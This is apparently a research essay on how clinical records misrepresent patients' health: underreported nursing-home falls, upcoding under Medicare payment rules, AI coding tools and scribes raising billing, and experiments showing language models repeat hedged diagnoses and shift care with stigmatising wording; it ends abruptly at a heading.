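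Some homes may not have learned how badly the resident was hurt. Homes left out 54% of falls among short-stay residents, many of whom may never have come back, and 27% among long-stay residents. But when Sanghavi and Chen counted only residents who returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, 40% of the falls were still missing. Staff are unlikely to have overlooked so many broken bones in people they were caring for again. They may have neglected to correct an assessment they had already sent, or chosen not to.

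Sanghavi and Chen found that nursing homes in states with more complete reporting of falls tended to report pressure ulcers less completely. General dishonesty alone does not easily explain this, because if some homes hid all bad news and others hid none, the two reporting rates should rise and fall together.

Lawsuits over altered charts prove that deliberate concealment happens, but none of these studies shows how often. A missing fall has the same effect on a label whether a nurse forgot it or hid it. The motive still helps developers predict where falls will be missing, because concealment should be most common where a recorded fall would be most damaging to the home.

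### Recording rates differ between institutions and patients

Sanghavi and Chen grouped nursing homes by the share of their serious falls they reported. About 3,900 homes reported fewer than half, averaging 33%, and about 3,800 reported more than 80%, averaging 94%. The true rates of serious falls in the two groups were almost the same, at 1.2 and 1.3 hospital stays per 100 residents. The assessments would show about 0.4 in the first group and 1.2 in the second, so a model trained on them would predict three times the risk in the second group.

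Chance explains some of this gap. Homes in both groups averaged only about seven such falls over seven years, so a home that usually reports 60% could easily end up in either group. Chance matters less for a model trained on a home's state, ownership or location, because chance differences cancel out across thousands of falls. Rural homes failed to report 31% of falls in the inspector general's data and other homes 48%, a difference far too large to be chance.

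Published fall rates exaggerate differences in the same way. Suppose the reporting rates that the inspector general found for falls leading to a hospital stay apply to all serious falls. A home with a published fall rate of 2% would then have a true rate of about 6%, and one with a published rate of 5% would have a true rate of about 7.5%. The second home would look two and a half times as dangerous as the first, though its residents' true risk would be only a quarter higher.

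Recording also differs between groups of patients. Nursing homes failed to report 48% of men's falls and 41% of women's. They failed to report 55% of falls among residents under 65, compared with 38% among those aged 85 or over. In Sanghavi's earlier work, homes reported falls by Black residents at a much lower rate than falls by White residents. White residents were more than twice as likely to go to hospital after a serious fall, so the missing reports exaggerate a real difference.

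The pattern is reversed for pressure ulcers, which Black residents suffered about twice as often as White residents. Homes that reported ulcers more completely had a higher share of Black residents. Sanghavi and Chen suggest that homes are most accurate at reporting the events they see most often. If so, the recording rate *s* rises with the true risk *p*, and the records exaggerate differences between groups for both kinds of harm.

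In the 2018 sample, teaching hospitals missed 62% of harm and other hospitals 46%, perhaps because their more complex care makes harm harder to recognise. Hospitals also differ in which kinds of harm they consider reportable.

### Software that searches notes for harm

Much unreported harm leaves signs in the chart, so software may be able to recover some of it. For *Accuracy of Minimum Data Set Fall Assessments in Long-Term Care Residents* (2024), Graham, Li and colleagues wrote rules to find falls in the notes of residents at 114 VA long-term care facilities. They then read the charts of 200 patients by hand and found that 99% of the falls the software had flagged were real. This figure is the software's precision, which doesn't measure how many falls the rules missed.

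Falls suit this approach because staff usually call them falls. Detecting other kinds of harm takes the reasoning used in a trigger review, such as connecting a stopped drug with the bleeding that came before it. Language models are better suited to this than fixed rules because they can process several notes at once and do not depend on particular words. The Betsy Lehman Center wants hospitals to monitor electronic records automatically for harm instead of relying on staff to report it.

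Any such model needs a reference standard, and the obvious one is a physician's review of the same charts, but reviews of the same charts can differ. In *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology*, two teams at a Swedish university hospital used different methods to review the same 350 orthopaedic admissions. They found 160 adverse events between them, and each team's physicians then had to look again at events that only the other team had found. A language model that disagrees with one reviewer may therefore be right.

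The harder problem is harm that the chart omits. Suppose care harms 100 patients, physicians can find signs of harm in 70 of the patients' charts, and a model identifies 63 of those 70. The model's measured recall is 90%, but it has found only 63% of the harmed patients. Its measured recall would also be 90% if the charts showed signs of harm for only 20 patients and it found 18.

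## How records change with payment rules and billing software

Counts of unreported harm show how much a record leaves out, but rarely why. Changes in payment are a better test of motive. If Medicare starts paying more for a diagnosis on 1 October, patients are no sicker that day than the day before, so a sudden jump in the diagnosis must come from how hospitals record it. Economists call such a change a natural experiment. The United States has many of them because Medicare adjusts its hospital payments every year and sometimes rewrites the rules.

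### How a diagnosis raises a payment

Since 1983, Medicare has paid hospitals a flat amount for each stay instead of a fee for each service. *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2016) describes how that amount is calculated. The main diagnosis or procedure puts the stay in a base category, such as "Heart Failure and Shock". Each base category has up to three versions, and which one applies depends only on whether the secondary diagnoses on the claim include a complicating condition or a major complicating condition. Medicare multiplies the version's weight by the hospital's base rate, which in 2008 ranged from about $2,992 to $7,541 depending on local costs.

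Suppose a hospital has a base rate of $6,000, and a pneumonia stay has a weight of 0.7 without complications, 0.9 with a complication and 1.3 with a major one. The hospital receives $4,200, $5,400 or $7,800, so documenting one major complication can add $3,600. A second adds nothing, so the hospital has a strong reason to find the first but, as far as this payment goes, no reason to look for another. The recording rate *s* for a condition can therefore depend on what else the patient has.

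In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run patients' Medicare coverage and receive a monthly amount for each member. The amount rises with a risk score that Medicare calculates mainly from the member's recorded chronic conditions, which is meant to stop insurers from avoiding sick people. Doctors have to document these conditions again every year, so a member whose diabetes isn't recorded one year is counted as not having it. In traditional Medicare, diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors, so doctors have less reason to list them all.

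### Fuller coding or inflated bills

Hospitals that code more diagnoses when the price rises may be doing one of two things, which Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2019) call bill inflation and costly coding in an earlier version of their paper. Bill inflation means reporting conditions that a thorough audit would remove. Under costly coding, the conditions are real, but hospitals had left them out because documenting them took more work than it was worth. In the formula, bill inflation raises *f* and costly coding raises *s*, and either one raises the recorded rate.

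Medicare's reform of October 2007 helped to separate the two explanations. Until then, a chronic disease was often enough to move a stay into a better-paid category. Afterwards, the hospital generally had to document a new acute disease or an acute flare-up of the chronic one. In 2006, 77.7% of Medicare hospital stays had at least one complicating condition under the old criteria, but only 40.3% would have had one under the new criteria. Both figures describe the same patients and illnesses, so if hospitals had kept their old documentation habits, the share of complicated cases in training data spanning the reform would have fallen by almost half when the rules changed.

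Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied Medicare claims from 2005 to 2009. Hospitals reported the top category more often when its extra payment grew, but only before the 2007 reform. Hospitals that already used electronic records reported the top category 2.0 percentage points more often after the reform than before, relative to hospitals without them. The increase came entirely from patients who did not have surgery. Among surgical patients the share fell by 1.87 points, perhaps because surgeons use the software less. Gowrisankaran and colleagues conclude that the effort of documenting mattered more than inflated coding after 2007, and that electronic records reduced this effort.

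Their best evidence comes from a case where better records cost hospitals money. After Medicare stopped paying extra for certain hospital-acquired conditions in October 2008, hospitals with electronic records reported relatively more of them, because these hospitals more often stated clearly whether the condition was present on admission. A hospital seeking only higher payments would have reported fewer, although the prospect of a Medicare audit also gave hospitals a reason to be accurate.

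These results predate software that suggests diagnoses, and later studies are less favourable to hospitals. Medical Economics' *Are hospitals upcoding patients to boost revenue* reports that researchers at the nonprofit RAND studied hospital stays in the highest-paid category from 2011 to 2019. After adjusting for patients' age, existing illnesses and length of stay, they estimated that the number of these stays would have risen by 13% if coding habits had not changed. They linked the growth beyond that to $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019, including $5.8 billion from private health plans. The $14.6 billion estimate could be too low, because the adjustment for existing illnesses presumably relies on diagnosis codes too, and thorough coding would then make patients look sicker in the adjustment as well.

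### Private Medicare plans

Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, found that people in private Medicare plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. They followed the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county as more of its residents joined private plans, because private plans may attract healthier people, which would make a direct comparison of the two groups misleading. Switching coverage doesn't change the county's average health, so if the average score rises as people switch, the likely cause is coding. If Medicare would otherwise pay $1,000 a month for a member, the higher score would add roughly $60 to $160.

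A model trained on records from both groups would predict more disease for members of private plans than for equally healthy neighbours in traditional Medicare. But Geruso and Layton's study does not show which group's records are more accurate. Doctors in traditional Medicare may leave out real conditions because they aren't paid to record them, and the study's comparison would count the difference as upcoding in the private plans.

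Auditors can check individual diagnosis codes against patients' charts. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2026) examined diagnoses that Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama had submitted for 2018 and 2019. In 247 of the 271 sampled enrollee-years (91%), each covering one member in one year, the medical record did not support the diagnosis code. The insurer disputed some of the findings. The inspector general had chosen types of codes with a high risk of error, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary diagnoses. If these codes were used as training labels, the notes in the same charts would not support most of the positive ones.

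### Penalties for infections and readmissions

Penalties give hospitals a reason to change where a diagnosis appears in the record. An infection typically counts as present on admission if staff detect it within 48 hours. Under the 2008 policy, a hospital can therefore lose money if staff note a catheter infection on the third day, but not if they note the same infection on the first.

Bastani, Goh and Bayati, in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, looked for signs that hospitals were recording infections patients caught in their care as present on admission. They could not identify these hospitals from reported infection rates alone, because a hospital reporting few hospital-acquired infections might have the best care, and one reporting many infections on admission might have sicker patients or quicker testing.

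The researchers compared states instead. Many states had required hospitals to report infections before the Medicare policy began, and some also took steps to make the reports accurate, such as requiring detailed information and an analysis of the cause. Hospitals in these stricter states scored better on most measures of quality and were probably better at detecting infections early, so they should have reported fewer hospital-acquired infections and more that were present on admission. The claims contradicted this. Under mild assumptions, hospitals in the other states were either reporting too few hospital-acquired infections or recording too many as present on admission.

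Bastani and colleagues estimate that 18.5% of the nearly 60,000 infections a year that hospitals billed as present on admission, or over 10,000, were acquired in the hospital. This mislabeling cost Medicare about $200 million a year. The estimate also assumes that patients in the two groups of states did not differ in ways the claims fail to capture. The researchers controlled for patients' past claims and demographics, which makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it.

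Earlier chart reviews had reached opposite conclusions. A review of 80 records at the University of Michigan found that coders often listed hospital-acquired urinary infections as present on admission. Federal inspectors reviewed a few hundred records nationwide and found little upcoding, but such infections are rare enough that a few hundred charts contain only a handful. Bastani and colleagues make no claim about intent. The Michigan team blamed miscommunication between nurses and coders, which would also explain why hospitals with better software recorded the timing of infections more clearly.

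This error makes two labels wrong. These patients would be labeled as never infected on the ward in training data for a model of hospital-acquired infection, and as already infected at admission in data for a model of infection on arrival. The second model would then be trained to predict these infections from warning signs in the patient's life at home, when the cause was a catheter left in too long.

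Readmission penalties affect the record more broadly. Medicare compares the number of patients who return within 30 days with the number it expects based on the illnesses coded in their records. If Medicare expects 170 of a hospital's 1,000 patients to return and 180 do, the hospital looks worse than average. If coders list more of the patients' existing illnesses, the expected number might rise to 185, and the same 180 returns would look better than average.

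Recorded severity became easier to raise in these years. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* notes that in January 2011 Medicare increased the number of secondary diagnoses it accepted on a claim from 9 to 24. That year the government also began paying hospitals to adopt electronic records, and value-based payment programmes gave hospitals a reason to make patients look sicker. Because these changes came together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Gowrisankaran and colleagues, in the 2019 version of their paper, count two studies from the period, by Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) and Ody and colleagues (2019), as evidence of costly coding, meaning that hospitals recorded real conditions they had previously left out.

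Before the larger form came into use in 2011, a patient with 20 illnesses and a patient with 10 could have equally long lists on their claims. A model trained on older claims would have learned little about the difference between them, and one trained on claims from both periods could wrongly treat the longer lists on the new form as a rise in illness.

### A simpler rule, but the same notes

Payment rules have also become less demanding. Until 2021, the level at which a US doctor could bill an office visit depended partly on how much of the patient's history and examination the note contained. According to *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, the history, physical examination and review of systems stopped counting towards the level on 1 January 2021. The change was meant to reduce paperwork. If doctors had been padding their notes mainly to meet the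 billing rule, the notes should have become shorter.

Apathy and colleagues compared notes, billing and time spent in the record before and after the change in payment rules, using data from September 2020 to April 2021 on about 300,000 clinicians in practices that use Epic's software. They found no meaningful reduction in the burden of documentation, according to Physician's Weekly. Billing changed more quickly than the notes. Visits billed at level 3, the middle of the five-level scale, fell by 2.41 percentage points to 38.5% of all visits. Apathy suggested in an article for Penn LDI, a health economics institute, that doctors may need more time to change a writing style they have developed over years. The later paper on primary care doctors cites studies of Epic and Cerner users that found only small reductions in documentation time.

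Four months is a short time to judge a habit, and these months fell in the middle of the pandemic. But the result weakens the idea that payment explains most of the padding, as does the unverifiable text in the notes of salaried VA clinicians. Templates built for the old rule keep producing the old text until someone deletes them.

Emergency departments did not get a similar change until 2023. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* describes the earlier standards, which counted items in the note, as encouraging copying and box-ticking. The emergency residents whom observers followed worked under those standards, and notes like theirs remain in the archives that developers use for training data. A language model trained on such notes can therefore keep producing long lists of symptoms years after the rule that encouraged them ended.

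A rule change also alters the meaning of structured data, such as the billed level of service that Comet learns to predict. Two identical visits, one in December 2020 and one in January 2021, could have different levels in Comet's training data only because the rule changed.

### The postpartum anaemia study

Software can change coding even when payment rules stay the same. Hospitals use AI scribes, as well as coding software that searches the notes, laboratory results and problem list for billable diagnoses. Insurers have accused hospitals of using both tools to make patients look sicker.

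*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed case. The researchers work for Blue Health Intelligence, a data company that belongs to the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers. They analysed hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025, from insurers with about 62 million members, and included only payment categories with more than one severity level. They counted a stay as complex if the claim listed a complication that put it in a higher-paid level of its category.

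The share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the 10% of hospitals with the biggest increases, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the others. To estimate the cost, the researchers calculated what the insurers would have paid if the mix of complex and simple stays had remained as it was in 2022–2023. Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and the researchers attribute about a fifth of that increase to coding.

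The researchers then looked for a diagnosis that should show up in treatment and chose anaemia after childbirth. Heavy bleeding during delivery can leave a woman with too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. The diagnosis counts as a complication and raises the payment. Severe cases need a blood transfusion, which hospitals bill, so it appears in claims. They put hospitals where the share of maternity stays with the diagnosis had grown by more than 30% in one group and all the others in a second.

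| Hospitals | Anaemia coded, spring 2022 | Anaemia coded, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in coded anaemia | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the fast-growing hospitals, 8.3 more women in every 100 received the diagnosis, but only 0.4 more received blood. If the extra women had been as ill as those who already had the diagnosis in 2022, transfusions would have roughly tripled, as diagnoses did, but they rose by only half. Wennberg and colleagues conclude that coding changed more than bleeding did, and estimate that the extra diagnoses cost the insurers $22 million over the study period. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's public summary, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, gives $22 million as the cost for a single year.

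At one hospital system, among the largest outliers in the country, diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth rose from 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. An insurer and its own obstetrician reviewed a set of the system's cases and found that fewer than 20% met established clinical criteria for the condition. If those cases were typical, at most 4.7 of the 23.5 women coded per 100 stays had the condition and about 19 did not, so the false recording rate *f* would be about 0.2. A model trained on these codes would mostly learn which hospital a woman gave birth in.

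### How well the study stands up

The chart audit is the strongest part of the study because reviewers compared the codes with patients' conditions, but it is also the narrowest. It covers one system that the researchers knew to be extreme, and they do not say how many charts the insurer reviewed or which criteria it used. The reviewers also worked for the insurer, which would save money if the codes were wrong.

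The comparison of hospitals is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers grouped hospitals by how much coded anaemia had grown, so they were bound to find that it had grown much more in one group. Only the transfusion figures add new information. Sorting by growth also tends to put hospitals that started low in the fast-growing group, and that group did start at about half the rate of the others. Some of its hospitals had probably been missing real cases. If 8.2% is roughly the right level, catching up would explain about 4.2 points of the 8.3-point rise. It can't explain the rest, because the fast-growing hospitals rose well above the others.

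Transfusion is also a strict test of anaemia, because a woman can have anaemia that deserves follow-up without needing blood. Many women with moderate anaemia after a birth receive iron, which the researchers did not count. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a comment by a clinical documentation specialist, notes that blood-loss anaemia is often recorded as a secondary diagnosis after childbirth, especially after a caesarean. If hospitals had been recording only the worst cases and then began to record milder ones, the figures would look much as they do in the table.

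The evidence that AI caused the rise is even weaker. The researchers had no data on which hospitals used which software when, so they relied on press releases, vendors' marketing and surveys, such as one in which 45% of 43 nonprofit health systems were testing or using autonomous coding in late 2024. The timing also fits only loosely. Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption, but in the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals the share of complex stays had already risen from 46.8% to 54.2% by the end of 2023, more than half of the three-year increase. They also cite research that found a similar upward drift between 2012 and 2019, when people did the coding.

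In the only direct comparison in the association's summary, a measure of complexity rose by 6.7% at a hospital that had announced a switch to AI and by 0.9% at other facilities in the same state. One hospital is weak evidence, especially since the insurers chose which one to describe. A convincing test would track every hospital that adopted such software, whether or not its coded complexity rose, and compare it with similar hospitals that had not yet adopted it.

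### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (August 2026) calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated and offers other explanations. Patients are older and have more chronic disease. Simple cases have moved to outpatient clinics, so the patients who remain in hospital are sicker on average. Coding guidelines now call for more specific diagnoses. The fact sheet also says that hospitals audit their own coding and that a human has to validate what the software proposes.

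The association cites a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index from 2019 to 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. But the index is the average payment weight of a hospital's stays, and hospitals that code more complications get higher weights, so upcoding would also raise it. The association also attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses over those years to sicker patients, who need more staff time and monitoring. This figure would be better evidence if it came from staffing records rather than codes.

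Ageing and the move to outpatient care may reasonably explain some of the rise in complex stays. They explain much less of the change in childbirth records, because the actual rate of anaemia among new mothers did not triple in three years at one group of hospitals while staying the same at another.

The association's argument is stronger when it turns to the insurers' own coding. It cites an estimate by MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. It adds that insurers describe their members as sick when Medicare is paying the insurer and as healthy when a hospital is billing it. The Blue Cross audit in Alabama fits that description. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI Enabled Scribing* mentions that Kaiser Permanente, which runs both health plans and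 hospitals, agreed to pay $556 million to resolve federal allegations of fraudulent coding. None of this shows that the maternity codes are correct, but it does mean that a developer shouldn't treat insurers' data as a neutral check on hospitals' data.

In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association returned to the subject and blamed AI tools for almost $1 billion in additional spending over two years, according to Niasse (2026), *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) gives the estimate as $942 million between 2023 and 2025, about 70% of it from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into higher-paying categories. The association's example this time was anaemia after major bowel surgery. The hospitals answered that the analysis lacked context. In LaPointe (2026), *Insurers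 say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, vendors of the software argue that their tools correct years of under-documentation.

The association observed in the September analysis that such diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", which makes them easy for software to find. When a doctor writes "anaemia" unprompted, the entry means she noticed the result and thought it important. When software finds a low haemoglobin value and prompts her to confirm the diagnosis, the entry may mean only that the value was below a threshold. The code may be correct in both cases, but in the second it adds nothing to the laboratory result. A model that has learned to treat the code as a sign of a doctor's concern will overestimate how ill the newer patients are.

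### AI scribes and the price of a visit

The effect of AI scribes on office billing is easier to study, because a health system knows which of its doctors have one. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) used billing data from January 2023 to April 2025 for 698 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who adopted a scribe and 867 who did not. It measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price a doctor's work, and compared how billing changed in the two groups over the same weeks. Billing in the two groups had moved in parallel before adoption.

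Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week, and saw 0.80 more patients per week. At 2025 Medicare prices, the weekly gain is worth $3,044 a year per physician. Insurers refused the adopters' claims no more often than anyone else's. A doctor with 20 visits a week would gain only 0.8 units from the higher billing per visit, so much of the weekly increase probably came from seeing more patients rather than from wording records differently.

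Holmgren and colleagues caution that the physicians volunteered and all worked in one health system. They call for further research on whether the extra units reflect more care or accurate coding, rather than upcoding. The steady rate of refused claims does not rule out upcoding, because an insurer that checks a claim against the note will find support for it there.

Estimates from companies and their customers are much higher. HIT Consultant, a trade news site, describes a case study by the research firm KLAS in which McLeod Health gained $1,004 per provider per month with the scribe Suki, after a shift in the visit levels it billed. That is about four times the gain in San Francisco. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) list further examples in *Policy brief*. Riverside Health in Virginia reported 11% more billed physician work and 14% more chronic diagnoses that raise risk scores, per visit.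 At Texas Oncology, the average number of documented diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. These figures are probably near the top of the range, because systems that gained little have less reason to publish a case study.

Dai and colleagues do not regard such increases as proof of upcoding. Busy clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions, and a scribe that hears the patient mention kidney disease may add it to the note, which would raise *s* in the formula. A clinician who accepts a drafted diagnosis without thinking about it would raise *f*. Dai and colleagues suggest that health systems compare randomly chosen recordings with the signed notes to see how much each effect contributes.

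Insurers and providers are on opposite sides of this dispute, but according to Axios, those who took part in a January workshop agreed that coding intensity had risen, particularly in 2025 as AI scribes spread. The workshop brought together leaders of health systems, insurers, technology companies and federal agencies, and led to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026). *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes how, by October, the institute was reporting that scribes and billing tools were raising health costs. Bruce's example, a health system with $1,004 more revenue per provider per month, appears to be the McLeod case, so it does not count as separate evidence.

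Insurers have begun to respond with their own software. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically reduced many claims for high-level visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level. A visit can now have one level in the doctor's record and a lower one in the insurer's, neither of them set by examining the patient. A model trained to estimate how demanding visits are would learn different things from the two records.

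### Which record is true

Claims data can show that coding changed, and sometimes that care did not change with it, but not whether the old record or the new one was right. For example, both explanations in the table exactly reproduce the anaemia rates recorded in the fast-growing hospitals, and in both, the true rate stays the same throughout.

| Explanation | True share with anaemia | 2022 | 2025 |
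|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller coding | 12.3% | *s* = 0.33, *f* = 0 | *s* = 1, *f* = 0 |
| Inflated coding | 4.0% | *s* = 1, *f* = 0 | *s* = 1, *f* = 0.09 |

If coding became more complete, the 2022 records missed two-thirds of the women with anaemia, and a developer should retrain the model on the 2025 records. If coding became inflated, retraining would make a previously correct model less accurate. Both probably happened, in proportions that vary by hospital. A model trained and tested on 2025 codes would score well under either explanation.

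Comparing diagnoses with treatments, as Wennberg and colleagues did, helps decide which codes to check first. But doctors also choose the treatments, and hospitals bill for them. A woman with untreated anaemia and a woman with an invented anaemia diagnosis look the same in a claim, since both have the code and neither has a transfusion. Their haemoglobin results would distinguish them, but those are in the hospital's record, not in the claim.

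## Experiments that feed models altered records

Payment data rarely show which version of a record is true, because hospitals, software and patients all change at the same time. An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing a few sentences in a chart and giving the original and edited versions to the same model. The patient is the same in both, so a consistent difference in the output must come from the change. Most researchers have altered the charts that a model reads after training. A few have altered the training data, which is closer to what happens when a model is trained on a hospital's old notes.

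### Extra text in the chart

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested the effects of both padding and unsupported diagnoses. They used 300 admissions for heart or circulatory disease, lung disease or infection from MIMIC-III, a public dataset from a Boston hospital. They gave a language model the notes written before discharge, had it write the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay, and compared its text with what the patient's clinicians had written.

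For the padding test, the researchers inserted notes until these made up between 5% and 50% of the chart. Some were summaries that another AI model had written from the earlier notes. Others were passages copied from the human-written notes, or template text with no facts about the patient. The inserted text had the same length and position in each version, so length alone could not explain differences between versions.

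Liu and colleagues found that copied and template text made little difference to the output. AI summaries made it slightly worse, and the effect grew with their share of the chart. When summaries filled half the chart, an AI grader rated the accuracy of the main model's output 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when copied snippets filled the same space. That difference is only about half the usual variation between two runs of the same model, but the direction was consistent. A measure of overlap with the clinicians' wording fell for all seven models tested as readers of the chart, including one that read its own summaries.

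The AI summaries led the readers to write longer texts with more claims that were absent from the clinicians' version, though hardly any more that contradicted it. Some of the extra claims may have been true details that a busy doctor left out, so part of the measured decline may not be a real loss of quality. AI phrasing did not cause the decline, since the output stayed about as good when the summarising model reworded the copied human notes without changing their content.

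The result for template text is mildly reassuring about defensive padding, but that text was generic. In emergency notes, Berdahl and colleagues found false claims about particular patients, such as a normal ear examination that nobody had performed. Liu and colleagues did not test padding of that kind.

Older models were more sensitive to repetition. In *“Note Bloat” impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022) trained models on hospital notes for four prediction tasks. Deleting duplicated text rarely hurt the predictions and sometimes improved them significantly. Adding duplicates to a chart could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. A pasted copy contains no new information about the patient, so those predictions depended partly on how often staff copied and pasted.

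### Diagnoses added as possibilities

Fear of lawsuits can make clinicians hedge, as the sonographers in the UK described. In their second test, Liu and colleagues examined what happens to a hedge such as "cannot exclude" once it is in the chart. They use the term "diagnostic overcall" for cases where AI software documents a possible diagnosis that clinicians would have left out. In their example, a patient keeps asking whether a cancer has returned, and the doctor writes that this is unlikely only to address the question. A model then interprets the note to mean that the doctor is considering a recurrence.

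The researchers picked a diagnosis absent from the patient's chart. An AI model reworded one passage of the notes without changing its meaning, and this version was the control. The model then added the diagnosis to the reworded passage as possible, suspected or not excluded, so the two charts differed only in that hedged mention. Some of the added diagnoses often accompany the patient's main illness, and others rarely do.

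The table shows how often the added diagnosis appeared in the summary of the altered chart but not in the summary of the control. It also gives the AI grader's accuracy rating for each reader on the original charts.

| Reader model | Accuracy rating (1–5) | Related diagnosis repeated | Unrelated diagnosis repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.72 | 31.2% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B (main reader) | 2.66 | 24.6% | 16.1% |
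| Llama-4-Scout | 2.48 | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2.35 | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.28 | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 1.92 | 5.8% | 2.5% |

For the main reader model, the difference between related and unrelated diagnoses could be due to chance. The two most accurate models repeated the most false hedges, perhaps because they pick up more detail of every kind. If so, better models will not solve the problem by themselves. However, Liu and colleagues tested only models they could run on their own computers, not the strongest commercial ones.

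The readers almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and stated it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. This is partly because the prompt told them to use only the notes and to hedge wherever the notes hedged, so a model that repeated the false hedge was following its instructions.

The main reader repeated diagnoses from longer hedges more often. When a second AI model wrote the insertions, it typically added five or six words instead of 16, and the main reader repeated only 10.2% of the related diagnoses and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. For insertions of similar length, the rates were similar whichever model had written them, but these comparisons involved few cases.

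Standard quality scores did not reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues made 70 comparisons between summaries of altered and control charts, using five measures of overall quality. Only two differences were statistically significant, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. A hospital that monitored its summarising software with such scores would see no change while unsupported diagnoses became more common in its discharge summaries.

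A clinician on the research team then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which one came from the altered chart. In 22 pairs, the clinician agreed with the AI grader about whether the diagnosis had spread. But the clinician judged only 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses to be genuine overcalls, and most of the others to be reasonable given the record. One reason may be that the researchers' software searched the chart for a diagnosis by its official title and a list of synonyms, so it could miss a condition documented under another name. Seven of the 14 overcalls spread to the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in the patient's care. The researchers had deliberately chosen a sample in which half of the diagnoses had spread according to the grader, so this result doesn't show how often overcalls usually spread.

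The experiment is good evidence that a hedge can pass from a chart into a summary, but weak evidence about how often real defensive hedges do. About 95% of the main set of insertions used the diagnosis code's official title word for word, which doctors seldom do. The notes also predate AI documentation, and Liu and colleagues tested only one round of insertion, whereas a real chart could pass through several.

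In real records, too, a suspected diagnosis can be coded as a confirmed one before a model is involved. In *Validating Acute Coronary Syndrome ICD Codes as Training Labels for Clinical AI*, Amponsah, Bunney and colleagues (2026) checked the codes for heart attacks and related emergencies in 619,599 emergency department visits against the treating team's documented diagnosis. The codes captured 94.4% of the cases, but more than a quarter of the visits with a code were not cases. In 80.3% of these 1,647 errors, doctors had suspected the condition and later ruled it out. A model trained on the codes would therefore partly learn which patients doctors suspect of having the condition. Amponsah and colleagues still consider the codes suitable for a screening model, because missing a heart attack is worse than a false alarm.

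### Words that doubt or blame the patient

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how words such as "refused" and "noncompliant" affect a model's treatment decisions. They wrote neutral cases of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 phrases in each case with wording that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient, leaving vital signs and test results unchanged. For example, a patient who can't always take his diuretics because he has difficulty getting to the pharmacy becomes "intermittently noncompliant" because of "trouble" getting there in the blaming version.

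Huang and colleagues asked nine models from American and Chinese companies to choose among four treatment plans for each case. They varied the patient's name, age, gender and race to produce 128 variants of each version of a case. All nine models shifted towards less intensive care when the wording was negative. A single altered sentence produced a significant shift, which grew as more sentences were altered. Phrases expressing doubt about the patient reduced treatment the most. The wording affected the models' decisions far more than the patient's race, gender or age did.

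The effect of a single sentence is the most relevant result, because few real charts contain many stigmatising or doubting phrases. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (Walker, Love and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 0.5 stigmatising labels and 0.09 doubting phrases per patient in MIMIC-III, and at least half of the patients had none.

Huang and colleagues gave the highest score to the most comprehensive plan, which for knee pain meant an MRI scan and a referral to a surgeon. A doctor trying to avoid defensive medicine might order less care. The experiment therefore shows that wording can change a decision, but not that every change was for the worse. Some replacements also changed the facts. One described a patient as "narcotic dependent" where the neutral version said he typically needs opioids in eight to ten pain crises a year, and this could reasonably make a model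 more cautious about prescribing more.

Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. Letting the model reason at length before answering reduced the shift but did not remove it. Having the model first rewrite the chart in neutral language helped less. In the main experiment, the models reasoned as little as their settings allowed, so the shifts there are probably larger than they would be with more reasoning.

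### Whether models recommend defensive care

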